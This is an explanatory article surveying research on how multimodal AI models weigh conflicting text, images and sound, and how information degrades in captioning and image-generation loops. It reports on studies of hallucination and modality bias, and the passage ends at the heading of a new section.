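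Even correct text can make a model's answers less accurate. Vo and colleagues wrote "Adidas" above a shoe with an extra stripe, and additions like this lowered accuracy by 4.49 points across their tasks. The brand name presumably strengthened the model's prior for the usual design. Attackers can exploit a model's tendency to rely on text over what a picture shows.

### Why does text often win?

In the connector design, the language model completes most of its training on text alone before it receives any image vectors. That text contains many facts about how things look, such as how many legs a chicken has or how many stripes are on the US flag. Vo and colleagues suggest that models inherit strong priors from this text. Developers of some other models mix text and images from the start, so the order of training can't explain strong priors in those models, although the text may still supply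 the same facts.

This explains the leg counts better than it explains the cat drawing, where both the word and the shape came through the image encoder. A likelier explanation for the drawing is that labels in ordinary pictures are usually right. For example, a zoo sign names the animal behind it, and a photo's caption often repeats the sign. Training on such images and captions rewards an encoder for representing written words and rarely penalizes the model for relying on them.

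Uneven learning speeds are another cause. In *See-Saw Modality Balance*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on vectors from a text encoder and an image encoder, and found that the dominant modality's loss fell faster. They then replaced one of the inputs with an empty one to see which the classifier depended on. It depended on the text for recognising hateful memes, on the photograph for recognising dishes, and about equally on both for a dataset about films.

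The usual loss for classification may explain why an early lead can last. This loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and it makes the correction to that answer's score proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the text of a meme alone brings p to 0.95. Then 1 − p is 0.05, and the correction is a tenth of what it would be at p = 0.5. The image part receives only this small correction from that example, so it learns slowly when the model can already predict the answer well from the text.

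In tests by Kwon and colleagues, the dominant modality was the one that was easier to learn for the task, which shows that text has no built-in advantage. They used frozen encoders and simple classifiers, so their results may not carry over to large language models.

### When the picture wins

Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?* describes a similar pattern in six larger models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers gave the models pictures and texts that disagreed, such as a polynomial's graph and an equation with a different root. For simple equations, the models relied almost entirely on the text. For polynomials of degree three or four, they tended to follow the graph, which shows the roots directly. In another task, the models had to say whether two points in a network were connected. They followed the written description for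 networks with fewer than 10 links and almost always followed the picture for those with 32 or more.

The researchers also tested each modality alone. When models had both the text and the picture, they tended to favour whichever they had handled better alone on that task. Even so, some errors that occurred with only the picture persisted when the model also had text that could correct them.

Favoring the modality a model reads more accurately makes sense when both sources describe the same thing and the only uncertainty is in reading them. Suppose a model must decide whether a function is convex from its equation and its graph, and it answers correctly 95% of the time from equations and 70% of the time from graphs. If its errors are independent and the two answers disagree, the odds that the answer from the equation is right are (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.70), or about 8 to 1.

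When sources conflict, the one a model reads better may still be wrong. Megagon Labs gives the example of a clear chest X-ray paired with a report of pneumonia. A model may read the report perfectly and the X-ray poorly, but the report may belong to another patient. The most useful answer would point out the conflict. When asked directly whether the image and text disagreed, GPT-4o was 87.3% accurate on the convexity task, but smaller models did worse.

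### When should a prior win?

Vo and colleagues call an answer "biased" if it matches common knowledge but contradicts the altered picture. A model can therefore have a high bias rate even if its answers are reasonable. For example, someone who glimpses a five-legged dog through fog should probably conclude that one of the legs was a tail, because the view is poor and dogs almost always have four legs.

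Bayes' rule describes how far evidence should change a belief:

odds after looking = odds before looking × P(appearance | five legs) / P(appearance | four legs)

Here "appearance" means that the picture seems to show five legs, and the fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 really shows a fifth leg, so the odds before looking are 1 to 9,999. This figure and the others in the table are invented for illustration.

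| | Blurred picture | Clear picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seems to show five legs when there are five | 60% | 99% |
| Seems to show five legs when there are four | 2% | 1 in a million |
| Likelihood ratio | 30 | 990,000 |
| Probability of a fifth leg after looking | 0.3% | 99% |

The blurred picture raises the odds of five legs 30-fold, from 1:9,999 to 30:9,999, but "four" is still by far the better answer. The clear picture should outweigh the same prior. The two answers are equally probable at a likelihood ratio of 9,999, and above that "five" is the better answer.

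The pictures in *CounterCount* were clear to people, so a system that saw as well as people do should have accepted most of the anomalies. But a language model receives the picture only as the encoder's vectors. The probe on LLaVA-OneVision's encoder was 95.26% accurate. If its errors were equally common for four and five legs, its likelihood ratio would be about 20, and anyone relying on it with a prior of 1 in 10,000 for five legs should still answer "four". So when a model gives the usual number instead of the one pictured, poor perception may be part of the reason.

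The right prior also depends on the situation. People seldom ask how many legs an ordinary dog has, so the question is some evidence that the dog is unusual. A warning that some pictures are altered should raise the prior much more. If it raised the prior to 1 in 10, the probability of a fifth leg in the blurred picture would rise from 0.3% to 77%. Alzahrani and colleagues gave their models such a warning, and average accuracy on altered pictures rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%. The word "bias" describes this failure to adjust better than it describes the use of a prior.

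Vo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and o4-mini a stronger hint. They showed each model an example of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, then told it that the next one had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, though it may sometimes have guessed "five" from the example. o4-mini gave the usual count in only 13.04% of its answers, down from 97.25%, but its accuracy reached only 8.30%. Its errors didn't come only from a strong prior, because it still couldn't count the legs after it had largely stopped giving the expected answer.

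Models in *CounterCount* gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22–36% of those with parts added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook. Some reliance on prior knowledge is also easier to defend when a part is missing. In ordinary photographs, one of a dog's legs is often hidden behind another, so a picture that seems to show three legs is weak evidence that the dog has only three, whereas a fifth leg has no such everyday explanation.

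## How do pictures distort what a model reports hearing, and sound what it reports seeing?

In a street scene from Selvakumar and colleagues, a model reports hearing an engine and barking, though the car and dog on screen are silent, and it misses the siren of an ambulance off screen. A driverless car with the same fault might not make way for the ambulance.

The model misreports the sound in the siren video even though both inputs are accurate and it only has to report what is in each. The task is different when a caption calls a dog a cat, because the caption is false and the model has to choose which input to rely on.

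### What happens to the sound inside the model

Selvakumar and colleagues measured this failure on 500 YouTube clips from AudioCaps, a collection with human descriptions of each clip's sounds. Half of the clips kept their own soundtrack. The other half got one that didn't match the picture, such as a man talking over running water for a video of a bird on a wire. The researchers asked models to describe what they saw and heard. A separate language model compared each answer with the human description and scored how well the answer described the sounds, from 0 to 1, with deductions for invented sounds. On a sample of 200 answers, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.816 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect.

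The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a small open model. It scored 60% for sounds on the matched clips and 23% on the swapped ones. Much of what it reports hearing in ordinary video may therefore be guessed from the picture, such as barking when a dog is on screen.

Selvakumar and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether the right sounds had reached the language model at all. A language model normally produces words using only the vectors in its last layer, which it multiplies by a matrix to score every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers. The researchers applied it at the positions that held the sound and kept the highest-scoring word at each one. In the last five layers, these words often named the source of the sound, such as "drill", "horse" or "keyboard", sometimes in Chinese. Words for actions appeared less consistently,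 and descriptions like "light music" were rare.

The decoded words scored 61.4% against the human descriptions, and they included the right sounds even for some clips where the written answer omitted them completely. The 61.4% measures recall, or how much of what was audible appears among the decoded words. The written answers' score of 23 also falls when the model invents sounds, so the 38-point difference doesn't measure how much understanding is lost before the answer.

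Suppose a clip contains a siren and a man speaking, and the decoded words are "siren", "man", "engine" and "door". Recall is perfect, but a written answer listing all four sounds would score lower for including the engine and the door. The lens also reads many positions, so it has many chances to find a correct word. The result is good evidence that the model often registers the right sound, but it doesn't show how well the model could distinguish that sound from a wrong one. Two other open models had similar gaps. MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 75.4% on decoded words and 22.1% on written answers, and VideoLLaMA 2.1 scored 59.9% and 34.1%.

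The next experiment, attention knockout, tested what prevents the sound from influencing the answer. The researchers zeroed the attention weights linking each new word to either the picture or the sound, in nine neighbouring layers at a time, and asked the model to describe what it heard. The table gives the approximate relative changes for Qwen2.5-Omni.

| Clips | Input blocked | Effect on the description of sounds |
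| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched | Sound | 10% worse |
| Matched | Picture | 10% worse |
| Swapped | Sound | Up to 50% worse, in the last layers |
| Swapped | Picture | 50% recovery, in the last layers |

On the swapped clips, blocking the picture in the last layers brought the descriptions of sounds close to their level on matched clips. The model therefore already had usable evidence of the sound, but the picture was overriding it. The decoded words alone could not establish this. The picture also interfered in the other two models, though blocking it helped less in MiniCPM-o 2.6. In Qwen2.5-Omni, blocking the sound did not change the descriptions of what was visible, so the interference ran only from picture to sound.

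Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that the model inherits this behaviour from its training on images. They gave Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that can't process audio, the same video and Qwen2.5-Omni's answer so far, then checked which word it would write next. Its first choice matched Qwen2.5-Omni's for 66% of the words describing sounds, and its top three included Qwen2.5-Omni's word for 85%. In one clip, a helicopter flies over a city, but the soundtrack is of a baby crying and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni reported hearing a "clear and distinct" helicopter, as a model without audio input would have predicted.

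These percentages probably understate how much the sound contributes. Qwen2.5-VL had access to the preceding words, and after "the sound of a dog" almost any language model would predict "barking". In the matched clips, half of the set, the picture is also a good guide to the sound.

### The asymmetry between pictures and sounds

An earlier benchmark, from *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024), tests the influence in both directions. It has 1,200 samples of video, audio or both, each with two questions. One asks about something present and the other about something absent, in the form "Did you hear [event] in the audio?" or "Did you see [object/event] in the video?". In one clip, a hammer is visible but the soundtrack has only speech and birdsong, and a model may claim to hear hammering. In another, the video shows dark clouds while thunder sounds, and a model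 may wrongly claim to see lightning.

Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly answered "no" to 86.5% of the questions where a sound suggested something that wasn't visible, but to only 36.5% of those where the picture suggested a sound that wasn't there. All six models that accepted both kinds of input resisted misleading sounds better than misleading pictures.

Poor audio recognition may explain part of this difference. The benchmark, CMM, also asks about absent sounds in recordings without a picture. Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly answered "no" to 39.5% of those questions, hardly more than with a misleading picture. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse without a picture (14.5%) than with a misleading one (34%). The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but a model can evidently report absent sounds without a picture.

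Leng and colleagues showed more directly that the picture caused the false "yes" for the hammer clip. The probability of that answer fell as they blurred the video. Similarly, adding noise to the thunder made the model less likely to report lightning. These are single examples, but in each one the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

The researchers trace some of the false reports to pairs that often occur together in captions. They measure this with a co-occurrence score, which for a single pair is:

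score = captions that mention both / (captions that mention the first + captions that mention the second)

The co-occurrence score for two things is the number of captions that mention both, divided by the sum of the numbers that mention each. If 100 captions mention birds chirping, 300 mention trees and 80 mention both, the score is 80/400, or 0.2. Two things that always appear together would score 0.5. In three open models, false reports were associated with higher scores. A model that has learned to associate trees with birdsong may report trees when the audio contains birdsong, or birdsong when trees are visible.

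A second benchmark, *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024), contains 2,136 videos, almost half of them with a soundtrack from another video. In three tasks, the model must judge whether something in view is making a sound, whether the source of a sound is visible, and whether the sound and picture match. In a fourth, it must write a description. The paper's breakdown lists 5,302 yes-or-no questions, although its introduction gives 5,816.

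Most of the six early open models tested scored near or below chance. Video-LLaMA answered "yes" to every question about sounds, so its errors can't be used to measure the influence of pictures. PandaGPT did best of the six on both kinds of hallucination, but adding a second input made it less accurate. It was right about sounds 64.1% of the time without the picture and 61.3% with it, and right about visible things 65.0% of the time without the sound and 58.5% with it.

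A newer model behaved differently. In *Don't Let the Video Speak*, Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) used the same benchmark and found that accuracy on questions about sounds fell from 76.8% to 74.0% as they added video frames. Adding the soundtrack raised accuracy on questions about visible things from 61.5% to 77.2%. The final scores match those they give for Video-LLaMA2-7B, their main model.

The fall of 2.8 points is small, and Selvakumar and colleagues report that accuracy on the same type of question rose from 73.0% without the video to 75.6% with it. They conclude that AVHBench's pictures aren't misleading enough to create a real conflict. The swapped clips in their own study, which they chose because the picture and sound had little in common, had a much larger effect.

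A model can resist misleading sound by ignoring its audio input. When Baid and colleagues trained Video-LLaMA2 to rely more on the soundtrack, it reported fewer sounds that weren't there, but its score for resisting misleading sound on CMM fell from 84.5% to 82.0%. They attribute part of the original score to the model ignoring audio.

### Spoken words

Most of these tests use sounds such as engines, barking and thunder. Speech can also name things that are not in the picture. If a cook mentions butter while the camera shows only dough, a model may report that butter is visible.

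Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SVHalluc* with 2,405 questions about cooking videos, divided into six tasks. In the first three, the model must judge whether the speech fits the picture, whether an object is visible, and whether an event is visible. The false events in the third task combine an action from either the speech or the video with an object from the other. For example, if the speech mentions frying and the video shows dough, the question might be whether someone fries the dough. The other three tasks concern timing, because a cook may describe a step before, during or after doing it.

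Speech did harm visual answers here. Adding the soundtrack to the video lowered Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on visible objects from 84.91% to 79.50%. On the combined events, its accuracy fell from 87.08% to 74.34%, and the scores with the soundtrack imply that it accepted about half of the events that never happened. However, it scored 80.34% on the same task with only the soundtrack, so a model can reject many of these events without seeing anything. The task is therefore an imperfect test of vision, and the result for objects is easier to interpret.

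The finding that added audio does not harm visual answers may therefore not hold for speech. The most direct test would have been to compare speech with other sounds in the same videos, which Zhang and colleagues did not do.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-Omni perceives the audio and the video well but fails to relate them. Poor speech recognition doesn't explain the errors, because the model's transcripts differed from those of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, by about 9% of words, and it accurately identified when the passages were spoken. But when asked whether the speech described the events in the video, it answered yes for every matching clip and nearly all the mismatched ones, for an accuracy of 55.10%. Adding a written transcript didn't help with this question.

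### Pictures against photographs

Selvakumar and colleagues tested conflicts between pictures and recorded sounds, which are both direct evidence of a scene. Tests in which a photograph conflicts with a sentence can't show whether a model prefers pictures or prefers direct evidence to claims. Piao and colleagues designed Tri-PvP to distinguish these two preferences.

Each item gives the model an image, a sound and a text that point to three different answers, and asks a neutral question. To indicate a cat, for example, the image can be a photograph of one or a sentence on a white background saying that a cat is involved, and the sound can be a recording of meowing or a synthetic voice making the same claim. The text is always a claim. The researchers created 2,000 conflicts about animals, emotions, environments and musical instruments, and presented each in all four combinations of image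 type and sound type, which made 8,000 items.

Five models were tested in each of the four combinations, giving 20 cases. In 18 of them, following the image was the most common response, often at a rate above 60%. Following only the sound was usually the rarest of the three single-input responses, typically at under 10%. Most of the preference for images therefore remained when the image contained only a written claim.

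The form of the evidence still mattered. Direct evidence had more influence than words in images, but less in audio. When the sound was a spoken claim, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image in 49.7% of cases if it was a photograph and 12.7% if it was a sentence. When the image was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed the sound in only 0.9% of cases if it was a recording and 25.4% if it was a spoken claim.

Piao and colleagues suggest that this reflects how developers train the encoders. Image encoders learn to represent what a photograph shows, while many audio encoders start out as speech recognisers. If so, the vectors may capture the distinctive features of a meow less strongly than they would capture the word "cat". Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, which would also account for why speech does harm in the cooking videos.

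The order of the inputs also had a large effect. The main test always put the image first. When both the image and the sound were claims, Gemma 4 followed the image in 75.9% of cases if it came first, 17.4% if it came second and 46.1% if it came third. Qwen2.5-Omni favoured whichever input came last. Averaged over all six orders, both models still followed the image more often than the sound or the text in every combination. Order alone therefore doesn't explain their preference for images, but testing only one order can greatly exaggerate or hide it.

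None of the three inputs in Tri-PvP is more trustworthy than the others, so the best response is to point out the conflict or report all three. When all three inputs were claims, Qwen2.5-Omni did this in 60.1% of cases and the other four models in 1.5% to 13.6%.

### Faces, voices and modality sabotage

Picture and sound can also interact when they match. In *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n to name the emotion in 7,442 clips of actors speaking with one of six intended emotions. The models worked from the face and voice together, the face alone, and the voice alone.

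When given the face and voice together, both models made errors that looked much more like their errors from the face alone than those from the voice alone. This was clearest in Gemma 3n. When it misidentified an emotion from the voice alone, it nearly always answered "neutral", but this tendency almost disappeared when it was also given the face. The researchers conclude that adding a second modality can reinforce the dominance of the first instead of correcting its errors.

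The comparison relies on diagrams showing which emotions the models confuse, so it is suggestive rather than precise. The models may also be right to follow the face, if it is the better guide to the emotion in these clips. Showing that they neglect the voice would require clips in which the voice is the better guide.

A related failure, modality sabotage, occurs when one confident wrong reading overrides the other inputs. Suppose an angry speaker is smiling, and a system has to choose between "happy" and "angry". The face suggests "happy" with 98% confidence, while the tone of voice and the words each suggest "angry" with 80% confidence. If the two emotions are equally likely beforehand and the readings are independent, their odds multiply:

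odds of happy = (0.98/0.02) × (0.20/0.80) × (0.20/0.80) ≈ 3.1

The system answers "happy" with about 75% confidence, although two of its three readings are right. If its confidence in the face had been 80%, it would have given "happy" a probability of only 20%. The rule for combining the readings is correct, and the error comes from the unjustified 98% confidence in the face.

Any input can sabotage the others in this way, whereas modality dominance is a tendency to follow the same input repeatedly. The emotion experiments don't distinguish sabotage from dominance, because errors that follow the face could come from too much confidence in each reading of the face or from a general tendency to ignore voices. Lowering the confidence of the face readings would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

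### Small open models and commercial systems

Evidence about what happens inside these models comes from open models, most of them small, because attention knockout requires access to a model's internal vectors. Outside researchers can test commercial systems only by examining their answers, and the results are mixed.

On SVHalluc, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.10% at judging whether speech fitted the picture, while the best open model scored 77.70%. It scored 85.17% at judging whether a described event was happening as the person spoke, while all five open models were near chance (50%). Its lead was smaller on visible objects, at 86.06% compared with 81.08%. A near-chance score from an open model is therefore a poor guide to what commercial models can do.

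Commercial models can also favor images. Gemini 3 Flash, the newest commercial model in any of these studies, followed the image more often than anything else in all four combinations of Tri-PvP, even though it reasoned before answering. It pointed out the conflict in at most 11.6% of cases in any combination. None of the studies tests the flagship models of 2026, so it is unknown whether those still report hearing an engine when they see a silent car.

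## What is lost when content is translated from one modality to another?

A single model that processes a picture and a sound together has access to both when they conflict. In a cascade, the next model receives only a translation of the input, such as a caption or a transcript.

A caption records only some of the details in an image. "A kitchen with a red kettle on the stove" doesn't specify which way the spout points or whether the window is open. If it leaves just 20 such yes-or-no questions open, it fits 2²⁰, or about a million, different kitchens. An image generator given this caption has to draw one of them. By the data-processing inequality, it can't recover the original answers from the caption, so it fills them in from its prior and produces an image that looks as complete as the original.

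A longer caption can answer more questions about an image, but its writer doesn't know which questions people will ask. Diesendruck, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning How to Ask*, using 200 samples from VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. GPT-4V answered 82.0% correctly from the photographs, while GPT-4 answered 63.2% correctly when given only GPT-4V's detailed captions. GPT-4 could guess some answers from the question alone, so 63.2% probably overstates how much the captions preserved.

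When a description leaves out details about people, an image generator fills them in, which can change the demographic makeup of a whole set of images. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-NeXT describe photographs of people in at most 60 words, then had Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw new pictures from the descriptions. The prompt asked only about the person's activity or emotion, and most descriptions used neutral words such as "person". Among happy faces in RAF-DB, a collection of face photographs, the share of women rose from 59.14% to 91.96% in a single pass, and the share of Asian people fell from 16.37% to 0.65%. The gender shift could have happened without the captioner misreading anyone's gender, because the generator supplied a gender where the description gave none.

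Some of the shift may come from the labels, because those for the original photographs came with the dataset, whereas LLaVA-NeXT labelled the people in the generated images. The share of women also rose in pictures of sports, so not all the changes followed stereotypes.

### What a transcript drops and what it adds

Suppose an automated phone service asks a patient whether she takes her tablets every day. She hesitates for three seconds, and then her husband says "yes" in a doubtful tone. The transcript reads "Yes." The word is correct, but the transcript omits the hesitation, the tone and the change of speaker, so a language model can't recover them from the text. If a speech generator later reads the answer aloud, it has to supply its own voice and tone.

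Speech recognisers can also add words. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran OpenAI's recogniser Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that impairs speech. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. In one recording, a speaker describes a boy who is going to take an umbrella, but in the transcript the boy kills people. The researchers classed 38% of the invented passages as harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. Invented passages were more common in recordings with more silence, which is typical of aphasia.

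The tests used the 2023 version of Whisper, so the 1% figure is weak evidence about current recognisers. The link with silence has more recent support. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes the same fault in recordings that contain no speech, with certain phrases recurring. When the audio contains little usable information, Whisper writes what is common in its training data, just as an image generator fills in kitchen details that the prompt leaves out. A language model later in the cascade receives only the transcript, so it cannot check the sentence against the audio.

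A model that takes in speech directly can in principle avoid both problems, but many such models seem to rely mostly on the words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) tested six of them on recognizing emotion in speech. They tended to answer "neutral" when the words were neutral, whatever the voice expressed, and scored close to chance when only non-verbal cues were available. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared direct speech models with cascades built on the same language model. On tasks that can be solved from a transcript alone, the speech model Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its cascade, but another, Qwen2-Audio, did not.

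Dropping the voice has one advantage, because it removes a cue for the gender bias that Holtermann and colleagues found in audio models.

### Losses over many steps

If each step in a chain keeps a given fact with probability p, and the steps are independent, the fact survives n steps with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, this is about 0.60 after ten steps and 0.36 after twenty. A ten-step chain can therefore lose about 40% of the facts even though each step looks reliable when tested alone.

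Losses in real translations are not independent of each other. In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024) started with 60 photographs of people, elephants, trains, apples, toilets or fire hydrants. GPT-4o described each photograph, the image generator DALL-E 3 drew a picture from the description, and GPT-4o then described that picture, with the cycle continuing for 39 rounds. GPT-4o, which had correctly identified the subject of all 60 photographs, also checked whether that subject was still in the pictures.

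The subject was still present in 68.3% of the runs after ten rounds, 50.0% after twenty and 40.0% at the end. If every later round had lost subjects at the average rate of the first ten, only about 23% would have been left. The fragile subjects disappeared early, leaving the robust ones. Averaged over all rounds, fire hydrants were present in 28% of the pictures, while people, trains and apples were present in around 80%. Conde and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how important each subject is in the training data. Some details within a picture are probably also lost more easily than others, since a captioner with limited space will include a dog before its bandaged paw.

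Invented details, by contrast, tend to persist. Once a generator has added a sunset, an accurate captioner describes it and the next generator draws it again. One of Conde's runs began with a child playing with a frisbee on a beach. The child was gone by the fifth round, groups of people appeared near the shore in the seventh, and by the nineteenth the picture showed robed figures under a mandala, surrounded by planets. Every caption along the way could have been accurate, so someone who compared each picture only with its own caption might find nothing wrong. The error shows up only in a comparison with the original photograph.

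### Do the loops settle?

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, ran longer loops than Conde and colleagues and reached a different conclusion. They used a language model to write 100 varied one-sentence scenes and ran each at seven temperatures, a setting that controls how random the captions are. All 700 runs ended in generic images that the researchers call "visual elevator music", such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, passed through people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room.

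| | Conde and colleagues | Hintze and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 | LLaVA and Stable Diffusion XL |
| Starting point | 60 photographs | 100 sentences of up to 30 words |
| Captions | Up to 1,000 tokens, "respecting the style of the image" | Up to 50 words, in "vivid, artistic terms" |
| Rounds | 39 | 100 |
| Main measures | Similarity of pictures and of the words in captions | Distances between caption embeddings, and clusters of final captions |
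| Conclusion | Drift without a fixed end point | Drift to 12 generic motifs |

Within a single run, the content in both sets of results moved away from its starting point quickly and then changed at a steadier rate. In the loops of Hintze and colleagues, the rate steadied after about 20 rounds, but successive captions still differed by a cosine distance of 0.13 to 0.22, depending on the temperature. A run that has settled on lighthouses therefore continues to produce different images of them.

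In longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes switched suddenly from one generic motif to another after several hundred rounds, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*.

Conde and colleagues also looked for temporary stability by counting stretches of at least four comparisons in a row in which successive pictures were more alike than the median. They found an average of 1.73 stretches per run, with an average length of 6.2 comparisons. This is weak evidence of stability, because a run would contain about 1.2 such stretches, averaging about five comparisons, if a coin toss decided whether each of its 39 comparisons fell above or below the median.

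The studies disagree mainly about whether different runs end up alike. Conde and colleagues compared images from different runs at the same round and found that the images grew no more similar over time. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the features a vision network computes for two images and is highly sensitive to small changes. On a scale where 1 means identical, two nearly identical bathrooms scored only 0.51, and a bathroom and an unrelated futuristic scene scored 0.20. Two runs that both ended in lighthouses might therefore score as quite different. But the words in the captions didn't grow more similar either, and that result is harder to dismiss.

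*The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck* (Kodathala and Vunnam, 2025) tested a single pass from image to text and back. It compared 150 pictures with versions redrawn from a description and reports "substantial perceptual degradation" in 99.3% of them. This test has the same problem, because LPIPS and the two other measures of visual similarity it used would also penalise a redrawn picture that showed every object correctly from a slightly different angle.

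The figure of 12 motifs also calls for caution. Hintze and colleagues obtained it with k-means, which sorts points into groups even if they form no natural clusters. They chose 12 because adding more groups brought little improvement. Some of the groups are broad, such as domestic scenes and food. The recurring lighthouses and cathedrals among the final pictures are better evidence of convergence than the number of motifs.

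The models and instructions may account for the rest of the disagreement. A request for vivid, artistic language in 50 words favours dramatic lighting over odd details. However, combining four image generators with four captioners also ended in clusters of similar pictures. The choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the captions changed between rounds, and the choice of generator explained 0.2%. Conde and colleagues found that DALL-E 3's pictures matched their captions slightly less well than GPT-4o's captions matched their pictures. Both findings can be true, because a step can lose a lot of content even if the amount lost is about the same for every model.

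There is strong evidence that such loops lose their original content. The evidence that they all end with the same few results comes only from fairly small open models with short captions. Both teams published their captions, so applying the same measure to both sets could settle part of the question.

### Loops that start from a picture

Diesendruck and colleagues found that loops starting from a picture stayed closer to their starting point than loops starting from a short text. In one loop that started from the words "a happy day", the pictures moved from a wedding photoshoot to an ordinary walk in a garden, and all of them fitted the starting text. A loop that started from a photograph stayed close to it for 20 rounds. The researchers' explanation is that a picture specifies far more than a short text. A caption of a photograph can only leave details out, while a picture of "a happy day"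 has to add people, clothes and a place, which the next caption then describes as if they had been in the original text.

The explanation makes sense for the first round. But once GPT-4o has described a photograph, the rest of the loop is the same as one that started with that description as text. Any lasting advantage must therefore come from how detailed the captions are, or from some continuing access to the original.

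In each round of Diesendruck and colleagues' captioning method, GPT-4V compared the new picture with the original photograph and revised the caption to remove the differences. Conde's loops also started from photographs but had no such check, and most lost their subject. Diesendruck and colleagues' few examples are therefore better evidence that checking against the original helps than that starting from a picture does.

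The revised captions raised accuracy on the VQAv2 questions only from 63.2% to 65.2%, compared with 82.0% when the photographs were used. On questions about charts, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 51.2%. Comparing pictures can reveal a detail missing from the caption only if the generator gets that detail wrong. If it happens to give a scarf the right colour, the comparison gives no reason to add the colour to the caption.

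*The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026) uses a similar design as a test. One model receives the target picture and each new drawing, and describes what is wrong with the drawing. The other model draws without ever receiving the target. They still communicate through text, but the first model can use its later messages to correct details that the second got wrong, such as the direction of the kettle's spout.

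### What substitutions reveal

The details that a loop replaces give some information about the models' priors. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, started loops from pairs of things placed side by side, such as a cow and a bottle of cola. They argue that captioners tend to drop things that rarely go together in training and that generators tend to add things that often do. To measure how strongly a system connects A and B, they repeated the loop and counted how often both survived:

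F(A,B) = descriptions that mention both A and B / all descriptions

Three loops of five rounds each produce 15 descriptions, so a pair that appears in nine of them scores 0.6. With GPT-4o and DALL-E 3, 246 of 400 pairs scored below 1, meaning that at least one description had lost or changed one of the two things.

Among these 246 pairs, the score barely correlated with how similar the two things are in meaning (0.046) or appearance (−0.178). But scores from three companies' systems correlated with one another at about 0.5, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the systems have learned similar connections between concepts.

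The three systems' scores may also correlate because some things are easily lost or changed, even on their own. When a loop started from a single thing, that thing disappeared or changed within five rounds in 26.4% of cases. A pair that includes such a thing will score low whatever its partner is, so if the same things are easily lost or changed in all three systems, the systems' scores will correlate. Separating the two explanations would require comparing each pair's score with the scores of its members alone.

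In a more direct experiment, the starting text asked for something displayed on a television screen, and the combination failed in 74.0% of cases. Adding an intermediate concept strongly connected to both the screen and the thing displayed reduced this to 42.7%. This supports the idea of connections between concepts, although the more detailed text may also have helped by leaving less to fill in.

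### Recovering an instruction from one's own picture

Unified models, which both read and generate images, can be tested on going from text to image and back to text. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) built UniCycle, a benchmark of 1,401 items, to do this. The model draws a picture from an instruction, then answers questions about it. If the instruction was to draw seven frogs on a lake, one question might ask how many frogs there are. A separate language model judges whether each answer fits the instruction.

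The benchmark's soft score is the average share of questions the model gets right, and its hard score is the share of instructions for which the model gets every question right.

| Model | Hard score |
| --- | --- |
| Janus-Pro | 9.9 |
| Show-o2 | 36.1 |
| BAGEL | 36.6 |
| UniCorn | 46.5 |

The hard score falls quickly as the number of questions grows because every answer must be right. If an instruction had five questions and a model got each right 82% of the time, independently, it would get all five right only 37% of the time. BAGEL could therefore have recovered most of the individual details despite its hard score of 36.6.

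If a model is asked to draw seven frogs and then count them, a wrong answer can come from either step. The model may draw six and count them correctly, or draw seven and miscount. Two errors can also cancel out, if it draws six and reports seven. A high score therefore requires the model's answers to match the prompts, but it doesn't guarantee that the pictures are right.

Han and colleagues made UniCorn by having BAGEL write instructions, draw several pictures for each and rate the pictures, then training it on the results. Part of that training was to reproduce an instruction from the best picture drawn for it, which is close to what UniCycle tests. Some of the ten-point gain may therefore reflect practice at this task. UniCorn also improved on separate tests of image generation, so practice is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

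### When an early description is wrong

Translation also happens within a single conversation. If a user uploads a photograph and asks for a description, the model's answer becomes part of the text it reads for every later question. Suppose the photograph shows an empty park bench, but the model's description includes a dog. If the user then asks what colour the dog is, the model may answer "brown", although it might have said there was no dog if this had been the first question.

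*Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested models by putting a false description of a picture into a conversation and then asking a question that the picture could answer. The performance of the open models fell by at least 31%, and they made claims that they would otherwise have rejected.

Unlike the later models in a cascade, these models still had the photograph, but they often followed the false description. A user who has no reason to doubt the description may also base their next question on it.

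## Why do benchmark scores and written reasoning hide answers that ignore the input?

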